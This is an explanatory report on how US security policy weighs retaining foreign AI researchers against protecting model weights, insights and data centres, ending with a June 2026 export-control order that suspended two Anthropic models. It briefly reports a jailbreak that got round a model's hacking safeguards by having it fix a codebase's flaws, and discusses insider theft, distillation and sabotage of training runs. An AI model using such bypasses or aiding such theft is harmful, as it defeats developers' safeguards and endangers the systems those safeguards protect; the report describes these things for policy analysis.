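# AI talent retention versus protection of models and infrastructure in US security policy

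## Who builds American AI, and what there is to steal

US security policy on artificial intelligence (AI) aims both to keep and attract the researchers who build the best AI models, a large share of whom came from other countries, and to protect what they build (the models, the methods behind them and the computing sites they run on) from theft and sabotage, above all by China. The people with the most access to a valuable model are usually those who built it, so restricting access also limits who can do that work. The two aims conflicted publicly in June 2026. For eighteen days the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two models from the AI developer Anthropic, and the company had to deny access to some of its own staff, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recounts.

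### The workforce

"Foreign" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people switch between them. A foreign-born researcher was born outside the United States, whatever their citizenship now. A foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen. Under US export law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected person such as a refugee.

A researcher from Beijing who comes to California for a PhD and then joins a lab there arrives as a foreign person, a foreign national and foreign-born. A green card makes her a permanent resident, so she is no longer a foreign person but is still a foreign national. If she becomes a citizen, she is no longer a foreign national either, but she is still foreign-born. Export law mostly uses the narrowest label, foreign person. An employer who releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United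 States has legally exported it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). People who count AI talent rarely know anyone's immigration status, so they count birthplaces and degrees, which they can find on CVs and LinkedIn profiles.

The most quoted figure is that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers come from abroad. It comes from *Voices of Innovation* (2023), by Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Using AI papers published from 2010 to 2021, they listed the top 100 US-affiliated authors separately by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, a score that combines the two. The three lists included 217 different people, whose careers they traced up to September 2022. At least 152 were born or educated abroad, including 50 from China (23% of the whole group) and 14 from India.

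The test was loose. Anyone with a foreign birthplace, high school or degree counted as foreign, so an Ohioan with a master's from Oxford would be included. Abdulla and Chahal left doubtful cases out of the foreign group, however, which lowers the count. The makeup of the list is a bigger limitation. Most people on it were late in their careers or retired, about three quarters held university posts while they published, and most of the foreign ones probably arrived before 2010. The list therefore represents the people who built the field more than those who train today's models, and many of the foreign ones have presumably become permanent residents or citizens.

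Data on younger researchers usually come from people who publish at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025, sampled this group for the 2019 and 2022 conferences and used the country of each researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. In MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), researchers with American or Chinese first degrees together made up 75% of those at US institutions. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, gives the American and Chinese shares separately. The Economist later applied MacroPolo's method to the 2025 conference.

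| NeurIPS authors at US institutions | Authors sampled worldwide | First degree from the US | First degree from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (MacroPolo) | 675 | 31% | 27% |
| 2022 (MacroPolo, split by ITIF) | 867 | 37% | 38% |
| 2025 (The Economist) | almost 4,000 | about 35% | about 35% |

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the full sample and somewhat more for subgroups. The shares of Chinese and American researchers, 38% and 37%, are therefore effectively tied, although ITIF concluded from them that the country now relied more on Chinese researchers. The rise from 27% to 38% is borderline, since two samples with that margin can differ by about ten points by chance alone. The 2019 count also defined a US institution by its headquarters, so it would include someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing.

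A second count for 2025 gives a higher figure than The Economist's. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) covered more than 10,000 NeurIPS authors and found that the Chinese-educated share of those working in the United States had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022. That would put the share near 42% if it started from the same 38%, whereas The Economist's figure would be a slight fall. Ma and Yang also found more Chinese-educated authors at the conference as a whole (57%, against The Economist's half), so the gap probably comes from how the two teams sampled and coded people. The US share can be estimated only roughly, at between a third and a little over two fifths.

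Some other figures attributed to MacroPolo are wrong. Just Security credits its tracker with finding that 38% of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. MacroPolo's tracker stops at the 2022 conference. Both figures appear in a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on a site where MacroPolo had earlier said it would publish no new work. The genuine data rule out the 72% figure. In MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020), 56% of China-educated top researchers were in the United States and 34% in China. By 2025, on Ma and Yang's count, 69% were working in China, so at most 31% were working in all other countries combined.

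A different 72% figure is sound. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, wrote that about 72% of elite AI researchers hold first degrees from outside the United States. That fits MacroPolo's 2022 count of the top 2% of researchers worldwide, 28% of whom had earned their first degrees in America. The figure describes elite researchers worldwide, so people should not quote it as a share of the US workforce.

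Citizenship figures exist mainly for the talent pipeline. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) put non-citizens at nearly half of the PhD graduates in AI-relevant fields at US universities. Data on the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are limited to a few examples. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers, all of them immigrants educated abroad and seven of them born in China, according to a New York Times story republished in The Star as *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though that list included marketing and design staff. These two lists are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the share of foreign talent varies a lot with how closely the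 people counted are involved in research.

### The assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in a file that a company can keep on a small number of guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that anyone who copies the file can immediately run the model and adapt it for their own purposes without paying for any of the research. The copy also reveals some of the techniques used to build the model. But the thief gets only one model, which will become outdated. Nobody can memorise the weights, so a thief has to take them out over a network connection or on a storage device.

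Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that developers use to build a model, such as a better architecture, a better way of filtering training data or a method that makes the finished model cheaper to run. The same training recipe may exist as code on a laptop, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who devised it, so a thief can hack the laptop, photograph the document or get someone to talk. An insight may take tens of thousands of lines of code or only a few sentences to express, and its length is a poor guide to its value. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked in casual conversation at a party.

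A stolen method can also carry over into every later model the thief trains, whereas stolen weights are one finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold saving each year. But the thief needs chips, data and capable engineers to use a stolen method. Some of the engineers' skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly write down, so a thief can hardly copy it from a file. A researcher who takes a job in another country takes this knowledge along without any theft, so for this one asset, retaining people and protecting secrets are nearly the same task.

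Someone with access to an unreleased model can exploit it without copying its weights. The version that staff use inside a lab is typically more capable than the public one and has fewer restrictions. Just Security argues that an employee who can only type questions into it may still obtain answers that count as controlled technology, and a test of whether a new model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may reveal dangerous information to whoever runs the test. Repeated questioning also makes distillation possible, which copies much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers.

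A smuggler who diverts a shipment of chips leaves the owner with fewer of them, unlike a thief who copies a file. An attacker can damage a data centre, cut its power or cooling, tamper with its equipment, or break in to reach the model weights stored there. An insider who can alter a training run may also corrupt the resulting model without taking any data. Most of the argument about foreign researchers concerns secrets getting out. Sabotage needs its own defences, and AI researchers seldom have physical access to data centres.

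### How a foreign researcher comes to stay

Most of the foreign-educated researchers whom MacroPolo found at US institutions in 2019 had first come for graduate school. A student visa covers the degree, and Optional Practical Training then allows one to three years of work. To stay longer, a graduate usually needs an employer to sponsor an H-1B, a visa of several years for specialised jobs. As Kraus described the system in November 2025, a lottery allocates 85,000 new visas a year among hundreds of thousands of registrations. Universities are exempt from the cap, which, according to *High-Skilled Immigration*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), keeps many people in academia who might otherwise start companies. A few researchers qualify instead for the O-1, a visa for extraordinary ability. The final step is the green card, and the law limits how many people from any one country can receive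 one each year. CSET put the wait for Chinese applicants at about four years in a common category for people with advanced degrees. Indians whose applications came up for review in November 2022 had waited at least eleven. The second Trump administration has set out to change several of these steps.

The green card queue matters for security as well as retention. Export law treats researchers as foreign persons until their green cards arrive, so an Indian engineer who waits eleven years for one is subject to the deemed-export rules that whole time. A Canadian hired on the same day for the same work may be free of those rules much sooner.

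### Where protection meets the work

Security measures hinder researchers more for some assets than for others. Stronger fences, backup power and better-guarded server rooms don't restrict researchers by nationality and change little in their working day, so hardening a data centre may not drive any of them away. Protecting model weights disrupts research only slightly more. Many people need to use a model, but few need to move the raw file, and a lab can let staff run experiments through an interface that doesn't give them access to the weights.

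Insights are much harder to protect than weights, because the people who apply a technique have to know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, since insights are spread across people, conversations and documents. They expect the basic measures to impose little burden, but at the strictest end of RAND's scale, a lab would need isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

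Such rules burden American and Chinese researchers equally, and either might prefer to work somewhere less restrictive. A rule that sorts staff by nationality also takes particular people off the work until they have a licence. Existing exceptions let firms share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. If researchers at frontier labs resemble the NeurIPS authors, a third or more of them began their education in China. None of the public counts shows how many of those researchers are still foreign persons, and so subject to such a rule.

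## How official US policy has ranked the two aims since 2021

The main official texts on AI and national security from 2021 to 2024 aimed both to bring in more foreign researchers and to stop rivals from stealing American AI. President Trump's AI texts of 2025 and 2026 keep only the second aim. None of these texts contains a rule for which aim takes priority when the two conflict, so any ranking has to be inferred from what each text orders, how firmly, and by what date.

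These policy documents also differ in legal force. A commission can only recommend policy, while a president can direct federal agencies through an executive order or a national security memorandum, though a later president can cancel either. Neither a commission nor a president can raise the yearly limits on green cards or H-1B visas, because Congress sets those by law.

| Text | On foreign researchers | On protecting AI | Force |
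|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, final report (March 2021) | Many more green cards | Export controls, investment screening, research security | Advice only |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Faster visas and easier routes for AI experts | Labs report how they guard model weights | Revoked January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25 (October 2024) | Their entry is a national security priority | Intelligence work against theft | Rescinded June 2026 |
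| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Nothing | Government helps labs against hackers and insiders | Recommendations without deadlines |
| Executive Order 14409 (2 June 2026) | Nothing | Protecting intellectual property is policy | Binds agencies; voluntary for labs |
| NSPM-11 (5 June 2026) | Nothing | Security partnerships within 120 days | Binds agencies; partnerships voluntary for labs |

### Both aims together, 2021 to 2024

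Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. In their final report, the commissioners treated immigration as a way to compete with China. They urged Congress to give a green card to anyone who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) at an accredited American university, and to double the number of employment-based green cards. In a separate chapter on protection, they recommended stronger export controls, closer screening of foreign investment, and stricter visa vetting to catch harmful research collaborations. The commissioners evidently thought the country could admit far more people while screening out a few.

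Congress did not enact the main immigration proposals. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have exempted many STEM doctorate holders from the green card limits, but negotiators dropped the provision from what became the CHIPS and Science Act.

President Biden could not change the visa limits himself, so Executive Order 14110 dealt with procedure. It gave the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 90 days to speed up visas for people coming to work, study or do research in AI. It gave DHS 180 days to review and modernise the routes open to AI experts, including the O-1 visa and the green card categories for people of exceptional ability. Several other tasks only required officials to "consider" a new rule. The order still contributed to a change in December 2024, when the State Department removed China and India from a list that had required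 many exchange visitors to go home for two years before they could get an H-1B or a green card.

On protection, Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models tell the Commerce Department who held the model weights and what physical and cyber defences guarded them. The order set no minimum standard for those defences, so a lab with poor ones could comply by describing them. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

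The order also began an "AI talent surge," which a release from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2024) described as a way to recruit AI specialists into federal agencies. Federal documents often use "AI talent" in this narrower sense, which has little to do with foreign researchers because the government reserves most civil service jobs for citizens.

Biden went furthest on foreign talent in October 2024, when the White House issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Section 3.1(b) made it US policy that helping noncitizens highly skilled in AI lawfully enter and work in the country "constitutes a national security priority". Biden's stated reason was that the American AI industry depends in substantial part on immigrant scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs.

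Three tasks carried this out:

- The State, Defense and Homeland Security departments had to use "all available legal authorities" to attract people with relevant expertise and bring them in quickly. This task had no end date.
- The Council of Economic Advisers had 180 days to analyse the AI talent market. The *AI Talent Report* that the White House published in January 2025 covered this subject.
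- The national security adviser had 90 days to convene agencies to explore faster visa processing for people who work with sensitive technologies.

Section 3.2, on protection, set similar deadlines. Biden gave the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to recommend changes to the country's intelligence priorities, to help spy agencies better identify threats to American AI. Intelligence officials and other agencies had 180 days to find the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways that foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or algorithmic improvements, so NSM-25 covered algorithmic insights as well as finished models. It listed insider threats among the methods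 that foreign states had used, along with research collaborations, investment schemes and hacking, but no task in section 3.2 restricted a researcher's access by nationality.

The visa task involved both aims most directly. Some applicants in sensitive fields need a security advisory opinion, an extra check by several agencies that can delay a visa for months. Biden asked officials to explore narrowing the criteria that trigger it, "as consistent with national security objectives". That request leans towards talent without putting it above security, and the recruitment task likewise required "all appropriate vetting". Biden also kept a 2020 proclamation by Trump that barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to their country's military-civil fusion programme, which channels civilian technology to the armed forces.

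NSM-25 had little time to take effect under Biden. Its 90-day deadlines fell on 22 January 2025, two days after he left office, and its 180-day deadlines fell in April. Trump did not rescind the memorandum until June 2026, so the entry of skilled AI researchers was still officially a national security priority in September 2025. That did not stop him from ordering a $100,000 fee that month on new H-1B workers coming from abroad.

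### Trump's AI texts, 2025 and 2026

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the new administration's first full statement on AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed it along with David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and international AI diplomacy. The workforce sections covered retraining American workers and training more electricians and technicians for data centres. The plan also recommended recruiting leading AI researchers into federal agencies, but it had no proposal on immigration.

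The plan did recommend that the Defense Department, DHS, intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre work with leading developers to protect their labs from hackers, insider threats and other security risks. Like the plan's other recommendations, this one had no deadline.

Not everyone involved in the omission of immigration was known to be hostile to it. In December 2024, some Trump supporters attacked Sriram Krishnan's appointment as a White House AI adviser because he had called for lifting green card limits. Sacks defended him, saying that Krishnan wanted to end only the per-country limits and that many on the right still supported admitting a limited number of highly skilled immigrants. In June 2024, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Trump had promised green cards to foreign graduates of American colleges, though his campaign soon narrowed the promise to the most skilled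 graduates after strict vetting.

The Trump administration moved to drop at least one protection. In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department had issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

Two texts came out within a few days of each other in June 2026. The first, Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), made it policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Most of the tasks it set concern cyber defence and had deadlines of 30 or 60 days. It also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI labs. Under this framework, a developer could give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities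 for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government's access would come with requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, so the order at least takes account of the risk that secrets could leak from the agency testing a model.

Executive Order 14409 also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. The Commerce Department used a separate authority, export control law, when it imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic the same month. The order's only clause on recruitment gave the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the United States Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme.

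Trump signed the second text on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. This removed the declaration on skilled noncitizens, and the new memorandum has no clause on visas, immigration or foreign researchers.

Its main protection clause is section 4(c). The defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The help may include:

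- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- assistance with vetting personnel;
- security research that companies cannot undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres.

The clause also names malicious distillation as a threat. Government Executive (2026) linked this to the White House's accusation in April that China was distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Of the items in the clause, vetting most directly concerns a lab's own researchers, but the clause does not specify whom the government would help to vet, for what, or whether citizenship would matter.

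A lab can decline all of this, but Trump was firmer with companies that sell AI to national security agencies. Section 3(b) of the memorandum directs those agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is to rigorously test the confidentiality and integrity of the AI systems that the agencies adopt. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell expected the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. A supplier may therefore have to secure the AI it sells to the Pentagon, but it faces no similar pressure to secure the research it keeps to itself.

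On talent, section 5(a) directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to bring technical AI staff into government. Under section 5(b), officials had 120 days to "initiate efforts" to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of experts outside government who could help when needed. Neither clause helps foreign researchers enter or stay in the country.

The White House fact sheet explaining why the administration replaced NSM-25 called the old memorandum outdated. It said the memorandum's "ideological mandates" burdened AI adoption and that it made the armed forces depend on single suppliers. The fact sheet did not mention the priority on skilled noncitizens.

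### What followed by NSPM-11's deadline

The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026. The public record shows some activity on protection, but little of it can be clearly traced to the memorandum. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency had taken a key role in the voluntary testing of models, but that programme comes from Executive Order 14409 rather than the memorandum. In September, US security agencies warned of malicious distillation by Chinese AI companies, a threat named in section 4(c), but this was a public warning rather than a partnership with a lab.

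The most direct sign of a partnership came on 8 December, two months after the deadline, when the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that were "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency was responding to reports that it had slowed the labs' work, and said its help let companies develop their technology "at full speed". The statement, as Lotz reported it, named no company and did not mention NSPM-11. It is evidence that the collaboration exists, but not that it began by October or because of the memorandum.

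A missed deadline would be hard to detect. Section 4(c) requires partnerships but not public reporting on them, and companies have reasons to keep their security arrangements quiet. Officials only had to initiate efforts on the expert reserve, so a planning meeting might have met the requirement. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain further tasks on either aim.

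### The visa rules beside them

The policies that most directly affect foreign researchers are not part of the AI policy documents. None of the measures below has a separate category for AI.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B entry fee | New hires coming from abroad | A judge voided it in June 2026; Trump extended the order in September |
| $103,265 H-1B petition fee | New hires under the annual cap, including graduates of US universities | DHS proposed it in August 2026 |
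| Wage-weighted H-1B selection | Everyone in the yearly lottery | In effect since February 2026 |
| Fixed limits on student stays | Foreign students and exchange visitors | DHS proposed them in August 2025 |
| Gold Card | People who give $1 million, or whose employers give $2 million | Opened to applicants in December 2025 |
| Student visa revocations | Chinese students in "critical fields", among others | Rubio announced the policy in May 2025 |

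Trump imposed the $100,000 H-1B fee by proclamation in September 2025. His main reason was that employers had used the visa to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. He also called this abuse a threat to national security, saying it discouraged Americans from careers in science and technology. That argument concerns the supply of American talent rather than spying by foreign workers.

Federal courts have disagreed about the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. One judge upheld it in December 2025 (Akin Gump, *Major H-1B Visa Changes*, 2025). In June 2026 another judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). The government asked an appeals court in Boston to suspend Sorokin's order, but the court refused on 24 July (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).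 A month later, Brown University told staff and students that the government was not enforcing the fee (*DHS Proposed Rule*, 2026).

Trump's H-1B fee proclamation was due to expire after a year. He extended it in September 2026 although the courts had blocked the fee, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*. The extension keeps the fee available if the government wins in court. The administration had also added other limits on hiring skilled foreigners, Anderson (2026) reported in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute.

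The newer proposal would also affect researchers already in the US. Official guidance confined the $100,000 fee mainly to people who apply from abroad, as Particle.news' *Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection Set for FY 2027* explained. A Chinese student who finished a doctorate at Stanford and took a job at a nearby lab could usually switch to an H-1B without the fee, so it mostly hurt efforts to attract researchers. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* proposes a $103,265 charge on all petitions under the annual cap, including those for the places set aside for people with advanced degrees from American universities. The lab would then have to pay for the Stanford graduate too, so the charge would also hurt retention.

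University researchers would fare better under the proposed charge than under the proclamation, because universities are outside the cap and the charge would not apply to them. The proclamation did not exempt universities, so a department that hired a postdoctoral researcher from abroad could owe $100,000.

In *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026), USCIS, the agency that handles immigration applications, says the fee is meant to recover part of the cost of running the legal immigration system. That cost includes national security vetting, but also immigration courts and record-keeping. If employers filled all 85,000 places each year and paid the full fee, it would raise nearly $8.8 billion a year.

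A new DHS rule weights the H-1B lottery by wage level to favour higher-paid workers. The Labor Department sorts jobs into four wage levels according to what others in the same occupation and area earn. A worker at the top level gets four entries in the draw, and workers at the levels below get three, two and one. Akin Gump expected the rule to reduce entry-level employees' chances of selection. Frontier labs generally pay enough for their hires to get four entries, while a new graduate at a small start-up may get one or two.

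The proposed limit on student stays matters most for doctoral students. Foreign students can currently remain for as long as their course lasts. DHS, citing overstays and weak oversight, proposed a fixed period of at most four years, after which students would have to apply for an extension. Many American doctorates take longer than that, so a typical AI researcher in training would need an extension to finish.

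Trump created the Gold Card on the same day he imposed the $100,000 fee. A large gift to the government counts as evidence that the applicant qualifies for an existing green card category for people of exceptional ability. The administration presented the corporate version as a way for companies to keep top graduates. Because the card uses existing categories, Indian and Chinese applicants can still face queues under the per-country limits.

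Only the policy on Chinese students is openly based on fear of China. In May 2025, Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or in critical fields. But in August, Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, about twice the number then enrolled. Around the same time, the State Department reported that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas of all nationalities, mostly for overstays and breaking the law. These figures are not evidence that many Chinese AI students were removed.

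### Stated rankings and inferred ones

In one explicit change of rank, Trump withdrew Biden's declaration that the entry of skilled AI researchers was a national security priority, and he did not replace it. The claim that he withdrew it because he thinks foreign researchers matter less than secrets, or matter little, is an inference.

NSPM-11's omission of immigration is weak evidence for that inference by itself. The memorandum covers how military and intelligence agencies use AI, so the administration could have thought that immigration belonged elsewhere. The Action Plan's omission is better evidence because the plan ranged from worker training to chip exports. A government that considered foreign researchers essential to winning the AI race would probably have included them in a plan that broad.

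The visa measures are stronger evidence still, since they impose actual costs, but they do not suggest that fear of theft has lowered the priority of talent. The H-1B fee is the same for a British engineer and a Chinese engineer, and neither the fee nor the wage rule depends on what they might learn at work. The administration mostly defended these measures as protection for American workers or as a way to cover costs. Its rules tend to select immigrants by how much they earn or how much someone will pay for them, which suits a rich lab far better than a start-up.

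Trump's AI policy documents also put other aims ahead of protection. The first pillar of NSPM-11 is adoption, which includes getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay", and labs may refuse the security help they are offered. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic was an exception, because officials used a binding requirement to put the protection of models ahead of the foreign staff who worked with them.

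## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to bar foreign persons from two of its models, he relied partly on the deemed-export rule, which aerospace firms, chipmakers and universities have worked under for decades. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the government had used export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

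### The deemed-export rule

The rule belongs to the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out most of its parts. An employer in the United States who wants to share something with a foreign colleague has to work through roughly these steps:

1. Check whether the thing is "technology" or source code. Technology means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Object code, the form of a program that a computer actually runs, falls outside the rule.
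2. Check whether the colleague is a foreign person, as export law defines the term.
3. Decide whether sharing would "release" the technology, which means revealing it. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release and that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily one.
4. Identify the country. The law treats the release as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.
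5. Find out whether exporting the technology to that country requires a licence. If it does, and no exception applies, the employer must get the licence before sharing anything.

Licence applications take a long time to prepare. Under BIS (2024) guidelines, each application can cover only one foreign person and must include that person's passport, visa and work authorisation. A lab with 200 foreign researchers on a controlled project would therefore need 200 applications. According to Just Security, officials also review each person's résumé to assess the risk that the technology will be passed on, and the employee cannot do the controlled work until they decide.

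BIS usually sets licence requirements by publishing lists of technologies and destinations. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. Lutnick used such a letter against Anthropic. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

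### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a much smaller group.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required the company to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

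Accounts differed on whom the order covered. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic could give access only to US citizens, while the company spoke of "any foreign national". Lutnick's term, "foreign person", was narrower than both because it excluded green card holders. An Anthropic researcher with a green card should therefore have been free to keep using the models.

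For everyone else, the order was much stricter than an ordinary deemed-export control. It applied worldwide, so the fourth step no longer mattered and a Canadian engineer needed a licence just as a Chinese engineer did.

Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all users because it had no reliable way to sort them by nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company said it couldn't block only foreign persons at short notice. Checking the nationality of account holders would not have been enough, because an American firm may have foreign employees and may have built the model into software that sends requests automatically on their behalf. Anthropic's executives had less than 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a New York Times report relayed by NDTV.

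Lutnick seems to have wanted the total shutdown. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official's account that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. Export law governs transfers abroad and to foreign persons, and Trump's executive order of ten days earlier had not created a power to ban a model outright. If the official's account is right, the restriction on foreigners was a legal means of taking the models away from everyone, which is why it covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

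### The reported concern and Anthropic's reply

The dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on 11 June. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was answering an official request for feedback. Officials had the National Security Agency look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". The next day they held three calls with Amodei and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily.

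David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, said publicly that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also quotes Sacks as saying that the administration acted reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 would soon return.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release and found no method that defeated them broadly. The company argued that no developer could currently make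 a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

Both sides accepted that a bypass existed, but they disagreed about how much harm it could do and whether Amodei had refused a reasonable request. Independent opinion leaned towards Anthropic on the question of harm. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted. The number of signatories later passed 150.

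Officials and their associates also gave other reasons. Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. A source told Albergotti that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, though Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

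None of these accounts says that an Anthropic employee stole anything. A Bloomberg analysis carried by Insurance Journal noted that the order coincided with growing worry in Washington about insider threats and stolen model weights. The week before, Senator Jim Banks had asked officials how the country could protect weights from China. But the analysis quotes no official who gave these concerns as a reason for the order. Barring Anthropic's foreign engineers from the models also would not have fixed the stated problem, a jailbreak, because any customer could try it from outside the company.

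### The foreign staff and the return of the models

Anthropic's foreign-person employees lost access to both models on 12 June, Just Security reports. They could still use the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Published accounts don't include the number of people affected or any project that stopped, so the harm to Anthropic's research is unknown.

Anthropic employees told the New York Times that managers' explanations had changed several times, NDTV reports. Some first heard that foreign companies might get access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Another asked whether the government wanted Anthropic to exist at all. The quoted messages show alarm about customers and the company's future, but none is about foreign colleagues planning to leave.

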